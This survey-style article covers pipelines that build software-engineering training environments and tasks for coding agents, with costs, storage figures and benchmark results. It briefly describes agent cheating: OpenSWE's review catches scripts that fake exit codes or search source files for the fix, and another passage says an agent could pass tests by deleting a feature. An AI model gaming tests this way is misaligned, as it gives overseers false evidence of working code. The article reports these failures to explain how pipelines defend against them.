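Guo and colleagues also did without log parsers. Nearly every test program ends by returning a number to the operating system, called an exit code, which is zero if all the tests passed. Their pipeline runs the relevant tests before and after applying the gold patch and keeps a task if the exit code changes from non-zero to zero. In manual checks, this rule was almost always right. However, if even one unrelated test always fails, the exit code stays non-zero and the pipeline discards the task.

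The rule also accepts some unfair tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues examined 778 tasks that had passed it and found 60 in which the tests couldn't start before the gold patch was applied. In one of these, from the Python library attrs, the developers added a function called `to_bool`, and their test imports it by that name, so an agent that wrote a good function but called it `to_boolean` would fail.

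When a pull request adds an image or other binary file, the patch GitHub supplies omits the file's contents, which also explains some of the losses in earlier pipelines. For example, a test in Pillow, an image-processing library, opens a small TIFF picture. Without the picture, the test fails even if the project is installed correctly, and the pipeline discards the task as if installation had failed. Missing files affected 30% of the candidates from Pillow and 22% of those from the plotting library matplotlib. SWE-Factory downloads these files separately.

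For a training experiment, Guo and colleagues collected 2,809 Python tasks without installing anything by hand, and used Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, to generate the trajectories. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 5.8% to 21.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on SWE-Gym, which required manual installation, had brought a model more than twice the size to about the same score.

### The disk fills up

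A large collection of tasks needs a lot of disk space, and training on it needs even more. In *RepoForge*, a Huawei project, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put a typical task image at 1.4 GB and a running container at another 7 GB. Reinforcement learning runs many containers at once. Sixteen tasks with eight attempts each need 128 containers, or about 900 GB. Once the disk is full, no new container can start, and expensive processors sit idle.

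RepoForge's 7,304 tasks would have needed about 10 TB for the images alone. To reduce this, its pipeline finds two images with similar dependencies, moves the tasks from one to the other, and reruns their tests. If the tests still pass, it deletes the spare image, and it repeats this until no more images can be merged. It also starts from very small base images and leaves out compilers and other tools that a task doesn't need.

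The 7,304 tasks shared 937 images, and storage fell to 102 MB per task, or about 745 GB in total and 0.8 GB per image. Sharing each image among about eight tasks accounts for most of the fourteen-fold saving, and trimming the images contributes less than a factor of two. The approach works best for collections with many tasks per repository, because neighbouring versions of one project need nearly the same packages.

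The Huawei group's model, trained from the open-weight Qwen3-8B, solved 17.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the group's own scaffold. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved 5.0% with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17.8% with it switched on. In the standard OpenHands scaffold, the trained model led 16.4% to 11.4%. Training used only 1,202 tasks for imitation and 160 for reinforcement learning, so RepoForge is better evidence about storage than about the effect of training on all 7,304 environments.

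### A hundred thousand tasks

Scale-SWE, a pipeline built at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, produced almost five times as many tasks as SWE-rebench (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*). It started with about 23,000 Python repositories. A language model read each README and rejected projects that needed a GPU, mainly passed requests to an outside service, or existed only for teaching. The remaining projects had six million merged pull requests. Another round of screening by a model left one million, and 100,000 of those, from 5,200 repositories, became tasks.

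An environment agent installs at most ten snapshots of each repository. For each remaining pull request, the pipeline runs the tests in the environment with the closest pull-request number, and drops the pull request if they fail. This yields an average of 19 tasks per repository. The method costs more than installing each repository once, but it works better for old pull requests.

Scale-SWE also keeps pull requests that touch no test file, and has a second agent write the missing tests, usually between two and ten. The agent runs its tests on both versions of the code, and all of them must pass on the repaired version and fail on the old one. To guard against the `to_bool` problem, the agent has to rewrite tests that crash on the old code because something they import doesn't exist yet.

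A third agent, which runs on Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Pro, writes the problem statement from the pull request and the tests. It is instructed to write like a user who has just met the fault, without giving away the solution. If the developers' own description is vague, it is instructed to "hallucinate the likely error message or wrong output based on logic", so some reports may describe an error message that no user ever saw. Scale-SWE therefore combines real code changes with synthetic problem statements and many synthetic tests.

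Four doctoral students checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and judged 94 valid. That is a good result for an automatic pipeline, but the sample is small, so the whole collection could plausibly contain anywhere from 3,000 to 12,000 faulty tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, make five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks. Of these 125,000 attempts, 71,498 passed. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, solved 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training on the successful attempts and 64.0% afterwards.

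The environments explain only part of that 42-point gain. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same procedure to SWE-Gym's tasks, the model reached 54.8%. In 2024, a model trained on those tasks had scored 20.6%, so a newer base model, a stronger teacher and more trajectories must account for most of the progress since then. Training on Scale-SWE's much larger and more varied collection raised the score about nine points above the SWE-Gym result.

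Most of the collection is also not public. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts about 20,200 tasks from 1,200 repositories in the part that Zhao and colleagues released.

### How OpenSWE builds an environment

Fu and colleagues made OpenSWE at GAIR, a research group connected with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They wanted an industrial-scale collection that was fully public, including the program that built it. They took pull requests from Python repositories with at least five stars and kept those that had a linked issue with some text and changed code outside the tests, whether or not they also added tests. This left 572,114 candidates.

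OpenSWE divides the work among four agents, much as SWE-Factory does. The exploration agent gathers the information the others need, such as the Python version, the required packages and the command that runs a particular test file. Its three tools list folders, search for files and extract instructions from a file. It starts with the obvious documents and looks further only if a later step fails for lack of information, because a thorough search of half a million snapshots would cost too much.

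The Dockerfile agent turns these notes into an image. In a trial run, many builds had failed because downloads timed out, so Fu and colleagues prepared base images for Python 2.7 and each version from 3.5 to 3.14, and copied the repositories from a local store. They also told the agent to put the steps that rarely change at the top of the Dockerfile. Docker saves the result of each step and reruns only from the first changed step, so an agent that corrects one package near the end doesn't have to wait for the whole system to install again.

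The script agent then writes a script that runs the tests. It picks the test files that concern the issue and adds its own tests where these don't cover the problem. The script must finish by printing the exit code in a fixed format, and the attempt counts as a failure if this line is missing.

The usual check then runs the tests before and after the developers' fix. The tests must fail before the fix, and every test must pass after it. This usually rules out an environment with a missing package, because its tests fail both times. It also rules out tests unrelated to the issue, because they pass both times.

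The analysis agent reads the log in either case. After a failure, it decides which agent should try again. For example, if Python can't find the `yaml` module, the analysis agent asks the Dockerfile agent to install it. If the script used the wrong path for a test file, the analysis agent asks the script agent to fix it, and the pipeline reuses the existing image, which makes the next round about five times as fast. If a snapshot needs conflicting packages or a Python version that is no longer available, the analysis agent marks it as hopeless and the pipeline stops spending money on it.

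After a success, the analysis agent checks whether the other agents cheated, for example by writing a script that sets its own exit code. A script that always returned the same code would already have failed one of the two conditions, so the agent's review matters more for subtler tricks, such as a script that searches the source file for the new lines.

A task that passes the check can still teach an agent little, or teach it the wrong thing. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the issue asks for a comparison of full commit hashes, the long codes that identify versions of a project, but the tests accept code that compares only the first seven characters. In another, the issue names the file and the text to change, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

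The whole process ran on 64 rented machines and produced 45,320 environments from 12,800 repositories in about two weeks. Each machine had 32 virtual processor cores, 128 GB of memory and a 4 TB disk, and the agents used DeepSeek-V3.2. The machines took jobs from a shared queue and worked independently, so a crash on one machine interrupted only its own jobs. A clean-up program deleted the containers that crashed jobs left behind.

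OpenSWE kept 7.9% of its candidates. SWE-rebench V2 kept 7.1% at the same stage, although it made only one attempt per repository. The rates are similar partly because OpenSWE accepted obscure repositories and pull requests without tests, which were harder to work with. If its machines ran throughout the two weeks, OpenSWE also used about 690,000 core-hours, roughly 70 times as many as SWE-Gym, for 19 times as many tasks.

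Fu and colleagues trained models on about 13,000 successful attempts by GLM-4.7, another open-weight model. With the SWE-agent scaffold, Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen2.5-72B scored 66.0%. With OpenHands, they scored 59.8% and 65.0%. These were the highest results yet for the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024, and they beat the scores of the same models after training on SWE-rebench. As with Scale-SWE, the results are partly due to a teacher model far stronger than the ones available for SWE-Gym.

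### Where $1.47 million went

Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 building the environments, or $1.56 for each pull request they tried and about $20 for each environment they obtained.

The machines probably account for little of the cost. Sixty-four machines running for two weeks use about 21,500 machine-hours, which would cost around $43,000 at $2 an hour, a rough price for a cloud machine of that size. Unless trial runs used up much of the money, most of it must have gone to the language model, which may process several long logs before a single environment works. If so, building environments should get cheaper as model prices fall.

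Sampling and selection cost another $576,000. GLM-4.7 attempted every task four times, and Fu and colleagues kept about 9,000 environments in which it had succeeded on some attempts but not most. This cost about $13 for each environment in the full collection, or about $3 per attempt. The cost per attempt is closer to $2 if the total also covers the SWE-rebench tasks they sampled for comparison.

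The two sums total $1.467 million, or about $163 for each of the 9,000 environments, with $99 going to construction and $64 to sampling. The figure rises from $20 to $163 mainly because Fu and colleagues didn't use four in five of the environments they built. The unused environments are still in the public release, and some of the tasks that were too hard or too easy for GLM-4.7 may suit another model, so $163 overstates the cost of the collection to its users as a whole.

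SWE-Gym's manual setup cost less per task than OpenSWE's use of agents. If the researchers' time was worth $50 an hour, SWE-Gym's 200 hours cost $10,000, or about $4 per task. The cost per task was lower because each repository they installed yielded more than 200 tasks, whereas OpenSWE has between three and four per repository. Automation did make each repository much cheaper, at about $70 in total for OpenSWE compared with about $900 in labour for SWE-Gym.

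SWE-Factory's nine cents per task and the $1,900 that Nebius spent on model calls for SWE-rebench V2 are far below OpenSWE's costs, but they cover much less. The Nebius figure excludes the computing for containers and tests, and SWE-Factory's comes from a test on 12 popular projects. Still, the gap is so wide that a careful builder could probably spend well under OpenSWE's $20.

| Collection | Repositories | Tasks | Image storage | Known cost | Released |
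|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (Dec 2024) | 11 | 2,438 | 6 TB | 200 hours of labour, 10,000 core-hours | Tasks, images, trajectories, models |
| SWE-rebench (May 2025) | 3,468 | 21,336 | – | – | Tasks, evaluation code |
| SWE-Factory (June 2025) | – | 2,809 | – | 4.7 cents per issue in a test | Pipeline, tasks, models |
| RepoForge (2025) | – | 7,304 | about 0.75 TB | – | No release announced |
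| Scale-SWE (Feb 2026) | 5,200 | 100,000 | – | – | About 20,200 tasks |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | over 3,600 | 32,079 | – | $1,900 for installation model calls | Tasks and images, plus 120,000 tasks with recipes |
| OpenSWE (Mar 2026) | 12,800 | 45,320 | – | $891,000 to build, $576,000 to sample and select | Dockerfiles, test scripts, pipeline, models |

### What a university group can afford

Fu and colleagues argue that costs on this scale exclude most academic groups, and their figures support this. A $50,000 budget would buy about 300 selected environments at $163 each, or about 2,500 unselected ones at $20 each, which is roughly the size of SWE-Gym.

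A group that downloads a collection avoids the cost of building one. GAIR's *OpenSWE* release includes the Dockerfiles, test scripts and pipeline, and its page also offers a trained 32-billion-parameter model. Badertdinov and colleagues supply finished images for the main part of SWE-rebench V2. Because of these releases, a small group that had SWE-Gym's 11 repositories to train on in 2024 has many thousands in 2026, though some companies hold larger collections that they haven't released.

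Using so many environments is still expensive. At 1.4 to 2.5 GB per image, all of OpenSWE would take up 63 to 113 TB. The real figure should be lower, because Docker stores layers shared between images only once. Merging images, as RepoForge does, would help less here because OpenSWE has so few tasks per repository. A few thousand environments would fit on one well-equipped server, and most groups will probably choose a subset of that size.

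Public environments don't always work on other people's machines. Fu and colleagues tested the roughly 21,300 environments in SWE-rebench by running the developers' solutions, and only about 18,800 worked on their system. Zhao and colleagues, who counted only tasks with a Docker image and validated tests, put SWE-rebench at just 7,500. A careful user has to rerun every developer solution before training, and may find well under the advertised number of usable tasks.

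The group then has to pay for attempts. Four attempts at each of 3,000 tasks, at $2 to $3 an attempt, cost $24,000 to $36,000 before training. The group can avoid this cost by using published trajectories if it only wants to train a model to imitate a teacher, but these don't help with reinforcement learning or with finding tasks that suit a new model. A group with the same budget for attempts as Pan and colleagues would now leave tens of thousands of tasks unused.

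## Can tasks be manufactured instead of mined?

OpenSWE got only three or four tasks from each repository it installed, because every task needed a suitable pull request. An installed repository comes with a test suite that may check hundreds of behaviours. A builder can create a new task by breaking one of these behaviours on purpose, without needing a pull request, an issue or another installation. In April 2025, Yang and colleagues used this idea to build SWE-smith, a collection of 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. Building it cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours.

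Later methods rely even less on what developers recorded. Some have a model generate the whole project, and others ask the agent to write a complete program instead of repairing an existing one.

### Install once, break often

SWE-smith builds an environment first and then creates tasks for it, whereas SWE-bench starts with the task. Yang and colleagues took widely downloaded Python packages with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, left out the 12 repositories in SWE-bench, and had an agent install the latest version of each. Using the latest versions avoids much of the trouble that outdated packages cause in mining. The average installation took 17 steps and cost $0.72. A team member then read each agent's log, picked out the commands that worked and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed. This took about 18 hours for the 128 repositories, and 17 others were too troublesome to finish.

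The pipeline then creates bugs. In the most productive method, a language model receives a working function and inserts a subtle error. The prompt includes suggestions, such as changing `(a + b) * c` to `a + (b * c)`. Suppose a project has a function with the first formula, and a test that calls it with 2, 3 and 4 and expects 20. The altered function returns 14, so the test fails and the pipeline keeps the bug as a task. That test becomes the fail-to-pass test, and the gold patch restores the original line. If the project's only test had set c to 1, both formulas would have given 5, and the pipeline would have discarded the bug because no test failed.

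SWE-smith makes bugs in five ways:

| Method | How it makes a bug | Tasks | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | A model inserts an error into a function or class | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ |
| Procedural | A program makes a random edit, such as removing a loop | 15,641 | 40.2% | none |
| Combine | A program merges several bugs from one file or folder | 10,092 | 96.9% | none |
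| LM Rewrite | A model writes a function again without seeing the original | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ |
| PR Mirror | A model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ |

LM Rewrite has a low yield because its prompt doesn't ask for a bug. The model writes the code as well as it can, and about two-thirds of its rewrites either work or contain errors that no test catches. The yield of procedural edits varies widely. Swapping the two branches of an if/else statement broke a test 49% of the time, but shuffling the methods of a class did so less than 2% of the time, since their order rarely matters in Python. Combining bugs nearly always works because each bug has already broken tests on its own.

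PR Mirror is the method closest to mining. Yang and colleagues first tried to reverse old pull requests mechanically, but this usually failed because the surrounding code had changed. PR Mirror instead uses a reasoning model to find the change in the current code and rewrite the file without it. The researchers tried it on 100 Django tasks from SWE-bench and recovered 92 of them, 84 with exactly the same failing tests. The pull request doesn't need an issue or tests of its own, as long as the current test suite covers what it changed.

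A model writes the problem text last. It receives the bug, one failing test, the test output and a real issue to imitate, and is instructed to explain how to reproduce the bug but not what caused it. The $1,360 covers this text for only about 10,000 tasks. Writing it for the other 40,000 at 2.54 cents each would add about $1,000, bringing the full cost to just under five cents a task, compared with about $20 for an OpenSWE environment.

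Yang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a single project, the web framework Flask. SWE-bench's method found 11 tasks among 2,434 pull requests, in an estimated 38 hours of work. LM Modify produced 267 tasks after ten minutes of manual setup, for $2.47 in model calls. The inserted bugs also exercised much more of the program, breaking 422 of Flask's 474 tests, while the 11 mined tasks involved failures in just 15 of 207. Developers write most tests alongside code that already works and rarely merge a change that breaks one, so a project's history contains few tasks that use those tests.

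### One image for hundreds of tasks

SWE-bench has a separate image for each task because mined tasks start from different commits and may need different packages. In SWE-smith, all tasks from a repository start from the same commit and need the same packages, so they share one image of the working program. Each task adds only a small text file describing the change that breaks the code.

The collection takes up about 295 GB, or 6 MB per task, compared with 2.5 GB per task for SWE-Gym. Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks built with SWE-bench's method would take up 50 to 150 TB. The saving applies to stored images, not to the containers that run during training.

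A drawback of this design is that the tests a bug breaks are already in the repository, so an agent can run the test suite and see which ones fail, whereas SWE-bench hides the decisive test. Such a hint can have a large effect. When Yang and colleagues put a failing test directly into the problem text, a student model trained on those tasks tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 379 for one trained on ordinary issue text.

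SWE-smith also covers only Python. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 8.4% of 300 tasks in nine other languages, barely more than the 6.5% it solved before training. In some failed attempts, it wrote edits that looked like Python right after reading files in another language.

### Commits instead of issues

A project's history also contains many real repairs that have no issue attached. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built tasks directly from commits, which are saved changes to the code. They looked for Python repositories with long histories, used fixed rules and a language model to pick out interesting changes, and pieced together the installation scripts partly by hand.

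The tests come from the commit if it includes any. Otherwise, a model writes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. A model also writes the problem description from the solution. Given only the code change, it tended to write generic descriptions, so Jain and colleagues also gave it the failing tests and their output. Human bug reports often include an error message for the same reason, to make the problem specific.

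Jain and colleagues found 8,135 tasks without requiring issues, more than 2.5 times as many as the same search would have found with that requirement. For training, they excluded the repositories that also appear in SWE-bench, leaving 4,578 tasks from ten repositories. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 3,321 successful trajectories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%.

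R2E-Gym is better known for its 51% result, which comes from making 26 attempts at each task and using two verifiers to choose among them. One verifier rules out patches that do worse than others on the project's existing tests, then counts how many of its own ten new tests each remaining patch passes. The other judges the whole trajectory, like SWE-Gym's verifier. Each verifier alone levelled off at 42–43%, but together they reached 51.0%. Generated tests often don't distinguish good patches from bad ones, and the agent's written thoughts can mislead the trajectory verifier. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of tasks, so the verifiers still missed many correct patches.

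### Bugs that nobody intended

Many of SWE-smith's bugs are small and alike. Yang and colleagues found that most of the LM Modify examples they looked at were simple assignment mistakes, such as two variables with swapped values. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) object in *BugPilot* that developers seldom create bugs this way, and that real bugs tend to be side effects of other work.

One pipeline gives an agent ordinary development work and turns the bugs it accidentally introduces into tasks. In SWE-smith's ready-made containers, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 invents a new feature and adds it, with instructions to keep everything else working. The pipeline then runs the project's existing tests. If any fail, the broken repository becomes a task, and a model writes the bug report from the failed tests. If they all pass, the agent continues. In one example, adding a token-counting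 feature required changes to several files and broke a test in a seemingly unrelated part of the program.

These bugs are harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.4% of them, compared with 65.9% of SWE-smith's and 63.5% of R2E-Gym's. When Sonwane and colleagues told the same kind of agent to insert bugs deliberately, Sonnet solved 54.6% of those bugs.

It is less clear that the accidental bugs are more realistic. When a language model sorted the bugs by type, the mix of accidental bugs was much like that of real ones, whereas SWE-smith's were mostly errors of logic and conditions. But SWE-smith's bugs are closer to real ones in size. The average accidental bug came with changes to 4.2 files and a net 416 added lines, compared with 1.2 files and six lines in SWE-bench Verified. Much of the added code is the new feature itself, which no existing test covers. An agent could presumably pass the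 tests by removing the feature, a repair that few developers would accept.

To measure the training value, Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 trajectories from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, then continued with 1,200 from each kind of bug. They report that the accidental bugs improved results by about two percentage points over other bug collections, with around half the data. A model trained on all the collections combined reached 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached 45.3%. Those scores were high for models of their size in late 2025, but most of the training data came from the older collections.

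### Tasks without a bug

A builder can also create tasks without an existing repository. In SWE-Playground, the pipeline presented in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025), a model proposes an entire software project. The project has to run from the command line, have several components, and implement its main algorithms itself instead of calling a library for them. The model divides the project into tasks the size of a pull request and lists what the tests for each should check. One agent sets up the files and the Docker environment, a second writes the tests, and a third writes the code.

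The tests therefore exist before the program does. A correct program will fail a wrong test, so passing is some evidence that both the program and the tests are correct, although they could share a mistake. Because the tests are so strict, Zhu and colleagues let the coding agent see them, but ask it to write its own checks first. The pipeline restores the original tests before grading.

A finished project can supply other kinds of task. An agent can insert a bug for another to repair, or add a bug that the test suite misses and ask for a test that exposes it. Emptying every function creates the task of rebuilding the library. Zhu and colleagues collected 704 trajectories from just 28 projects. They added the 28 trajectories for rebuilding libraries to the training set without checking them against the tests, because passing every strict test in one attempt was too difficult.

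Training on these trajectories raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 7.0% to 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified, less than R2E-Gym or SWE-smith had achieved with several times as many trajectories. SWE-Playground's model did best on SWT-Bench, where agents write tests that reproduce reported faults, solving 18.1% compared with 13.8% for SWE-smith's. Training only on repairs, with either SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym, lowered the score from the untrained model's 9.4% to 3.3%.

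*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to real software but needs only its source code. The pipeline, developed at Xiaomi, finds a working function that users can call from outside and removes its core for the coding agent to write again. An agent writes the task description from what the original code does, then runs that code on many inputs and records the results as the tests' expected values.

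Another agent reviews every check and loosens those that are stricter than the description. For example, a test may require a certain type of error but not the exact wording of its message. Because results are recorded from working code, a mistake in the original program may become part of the correct answer, and this review can't fully remove that risk.

The pipeline then runs each task in six fresh containers, where the tests must fail twice without the original code and pass four times with it. An agent searches the environment for leftover copies of the answer. Another agent makes four honest attempts at the task, and a reviewer looks for correct solutions that failed and incorrect ones that passed. Finally, a strong model attempts each task several times, and the pipeline keeps only those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This leaves 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages,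 with a median solution of 142 lines.

Ye and colleagues used these tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of issue repair, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs, the share of tasks where it passed at least 95% of tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. The filtering helped, since training on a random 3,000 of the finished tasks improved the model more than training on 8,000 tasks that had not yet been cleaned and checked.

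### Rebuilding whole programs

ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its user documentation, and the agent must write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent can run the program but can't read its code, so it has to discover what the program does by trying inputs. It also has to decide how to structure the replacement.

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) builds training environments from a starting pool of 30,459 repositories. For each suitable repository, an agent writes one script that downloads the build's dependencies and another that compiles the program offline. Other agents divide the program into parts and write tests that give it commands and files and check its output. The original program has to pass every test repeatedly, and a dummy program has to fail. The agents also check which code their tests reach and write more tests for the parts they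 missed.

This produced 1,648 environments in C, C++, Go and Rust, with an average of 404 tests each. The work used 137 billion tokens, or about 83 million per environment, so manufacturing tasks can take a lot of compute.

The measured gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on the scaffold. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fine-tuning raised the share of ProgramBench tests that Qwen3.8-27B passed from 34.9% to 42.8%, but the number of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests fell from seven out of 200 to three. Yang, Bao and colleagues also wrote a scaffold that runs analysis, coding and review in separate sessions. With that scaffold, the model passed 55.7% of tests before fine-tuning and 56.3% after. Switching scaffolds therefore added 20.8 points without any training, while training on the environments added 7.9 points with Claude Code and 0.6 with the new scaffold.

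*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, which has the agent build an entire Python project from a written specification instead of a compiled program. RepoFactory chooses projects with at least five source files, fewer than 40,000 lines and a test suite that passes without internet access. A model writes the specification, and a program checks that it mentions every function name the tests import. The tests come from the original project, so RepoFactory doesn't have to invent hundreds of them.

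RepoFactory then rewrites the tasks to make them more valuable for training. An agent can change the original program, the specification and the tests, and it aims to increase

Q = A × C × S

The first factor, A, is 1 if the reference program passes all the tests and an empty workspace earns no reward. Otherwise it is 0. The second measures how closely the parts of the program depend on each other:

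C = R / N²

Here N is the number of functions, and R counts the ordered pairs in which one function can reach the other through a chain of calls. Each function also counts as reaching itself. Ten functions that never call one another have R = 10 and C = 10/100 = 0.1. If each of the ten calls the next in a chain, R is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, and C rises to 0.55. The last factor measures size:

S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2

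where D is the number of outside packages the program uses directly. With 1,000 lines and nine packages, S is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The ten separate functions would then score Q = 0.2 and the ten in a chain 1.1.

Calculating these numbers takes moments, whereas an agent might need hours to attempt the task. The rewriting agent gets up to 12 rounds, and RepoFactory keeps a change only if the task still works and the targeted score has risen. The same loop repairs tasks that don't work at first. In a trial with 500 repositories, up to three repairs increased valid environments from 169 to 347.

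The full collection has 10,159 environments, with a median of 4,200 lines of code to rebuild. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 10,947 trajectories by a stronger model from the same family raised its score on NL2Repo-Bench, whose tasks also require building whole projects, from 23.8% to 46.4%. Without the rewriting loop, training raised the score to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from practice at building whole projects. The loop may have helped partly by making the tasks bigger.

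### How realistic does a task have to be?

The results of two experiments on artificial tasks seem to conflict. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from tasks with real GitHub issues, and another on 400 from tasks with generated text and tests. The first solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 27.8%. In their comparison for Scale-SWE, Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained on SWE-smith's tasks did slightly worse than one trained on SWE-Gym's, although SWE-smith has twenty times as many tasks.

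Both results can be right because R2E-Gym's bugs are real. Jain and colleagues replaced the problem text and the tests, but the code changes in both of their sets came from human commits. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with mirrored pull requests: a small model scored 7.7% after training on generated issue text and 7.8% after training on the developers' own. A model can apparently describe a real bug well enough for training. But each set had a few hundred trajectories, so a difference of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

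SWE-smith also manufactures most of its bugs. Yang and colleagues compared four methods of making them by training the same small model on 507 successful trajectories from each. The model scored 9.2% with PR Mirror, 8.8% with LM Rewrite, 8.6% with procedural edits and 5.7% with LM Modify. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the first three are tied and LM Modify is probably worse. LM Modify also accounts for 36% of the tasks in the collection, more than any other method.

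Many of LM Modify's bugs are the same kind of mistake, and that is more likely to be the main problem than how easy they are. Procedural bugs are nearly as easy, yet they taught the model about as much as mirrored pull requests did. When Yang and colleagues grouped trajectories by task difficulty, they also found no clear relation between difficulty and the student's score.

The choice of tasks matters too. Yang and colleagues ran their teacher on every PR Mirror and LM Rewrite task for their final model, but these make up only 13% of SWE-smith. A random sample would contain mostly other kinds of tasks and could train a worse model than SWE-Gym's real bugs, even though the best manufactured bugs are about as useful for training as mirrored real ones. The visible tests may also put SWE-smith at a disadvantage on a benchmark that hides them.

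*From Repositories to Training Environments*, a newer comparison that covers more collections, trained the same model on about 11,000 trajectories from each of seven collections, all generated by the same teacher. The table shows scores in percent. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of longer and harder repairs, and R2E-Gym is listed as R2E in the original.

| Training tasks | Problem text | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo-Bench |
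|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 65.8 | 42.4 | 23.8 |
| SWE-rebench | human | 68.8 | 42.0 | 23.1 |
| OpenSWE | human | 64.6 | 40.5 | 25.2 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | human in the main part | 62.4 | 36.8 | 24.0 |
| R2E-Gym | generated | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.6 |
| SWE-smith | generated | 59.4 | 39.0 | 22.6 |
| Scale-SWE | generated | 56.2 | 40.9 | 24.0 |
| RepoFactory | generated | 72.2 | 47.6 | 46.4 |

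The evidence that realistic tasks work better is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the three repair collections with human-written issues did better than the three with generated text. The order changes on SWE-bench Pro, where Scale-SWE, which uses generated text, came second of the six and SWE-rebench V2, which uses human-written issues, came last. Real code changes didn't guarantee a good result either, since Scale-SWE has them but scored below SWE-smith on Verified.

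Training on five of the six repair collections lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, and training on any of the six lowered its score on SWE-bench Pro. The model was already good at repairs and may have had little to gain from imitating more of them. RepoFactory's tasks contain no bug reports, yet training on them raised both scores. The size of this lead is uncertain because RepoFactory ran the comparison itself, and using equal numbers of trajectories probably favoured its longer tasks.

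Zhu and colleagues also found that training on other kinds of work can make a model better at repair. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on their 213 repair trajectories solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 trajectories of general project work made no difference, but also adding 183 trajectories of writing tests to expose bugs and 28 of rebuilding libraries raised the score to 17.0%.

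## Can an agent learn without running the code?

Every method in the last two sections requires the software to be installed, so that the agent can see the output of its commands and tests can check its patch. Since early 2025, several groups have tried to train agents without tests, without command output, or with a model that predicts the test results or output.

### Rewarding a patch for its resemblance

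The earliest of these attempts, Meta's *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), used no containers and applied reinforcement learning directly to GitHub's history. The team copied 4.6 million repositories and cut 24 million merged pull requests to 11 million by removing automated updates and other noise. For training, they chose pull requests linked to an issue that asked for a bug fix.

The model receives the issue and the full text of the relevant files, reasons about them, and writes its edits. If the edits are in the wrong format, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is the similarity between the model's patch and the gold patch, which Python's standard text comparison calculates as

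similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. This gives partial credit, so a group of imperfect attempts still gets varied rewards to learn from. But the measure can prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose the gold patch contains the line `if n <= 10:` and n is always a whole number. The line `if n < 11:` does the same thing and scores 2 × 9 / 21 ≈ 0.86. The line `if n < 10:` is a bug and scores 2 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.95.

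Wei and colleagues also addressed a serious fault seen in SWE-Llama, which edited every file it was given. They used another model to identify relevant files that the developer had not changed, and added these to the input.

Training ran for 1,600 rounds, each with 16 answers to each of 32 issues, or about 820,000 answers. The resulting model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time for models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Although training didn't involve running code, the evaluation relied on it heavily. Wei and colleagues generated 500 patches for every task and ran up to 30 model-written tests to help choose one. Two months later, SWE-smith's model, less than half the size, came within a point of SWE-RL's score with a single attempt per task. SWE-RL also gave its model the files in advance during training, so training didn't cover searching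 a repository or reacting to an error.

### Working in a repository that won't run

Searching and editing don't require an installed program. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia divide an environment into four layers:

- The file system holds the project's code.
- The terminal provides general commands for listing, searching and reading files.
- The sandbox combines the two in an isolated workspace, where an agent can explore and edit any repository but usually can't run it.
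- The Docker container adds the project's dependencies, so the program and its tests run.

One sandbox image works for every project, but builders have to prepare a separate container for each one. To measure what the container adds, Ludwig and colleagues had strong open-weight models attempt SWE-bench Verified with and without running code. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 80.2% with execution and 69.5% without. Two Qwen models lost 10 and 14 points without execution. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in other programming languages, the three models lost between 10 and 17 points. A strong model can evidently repair most of these faults just by reading the code.

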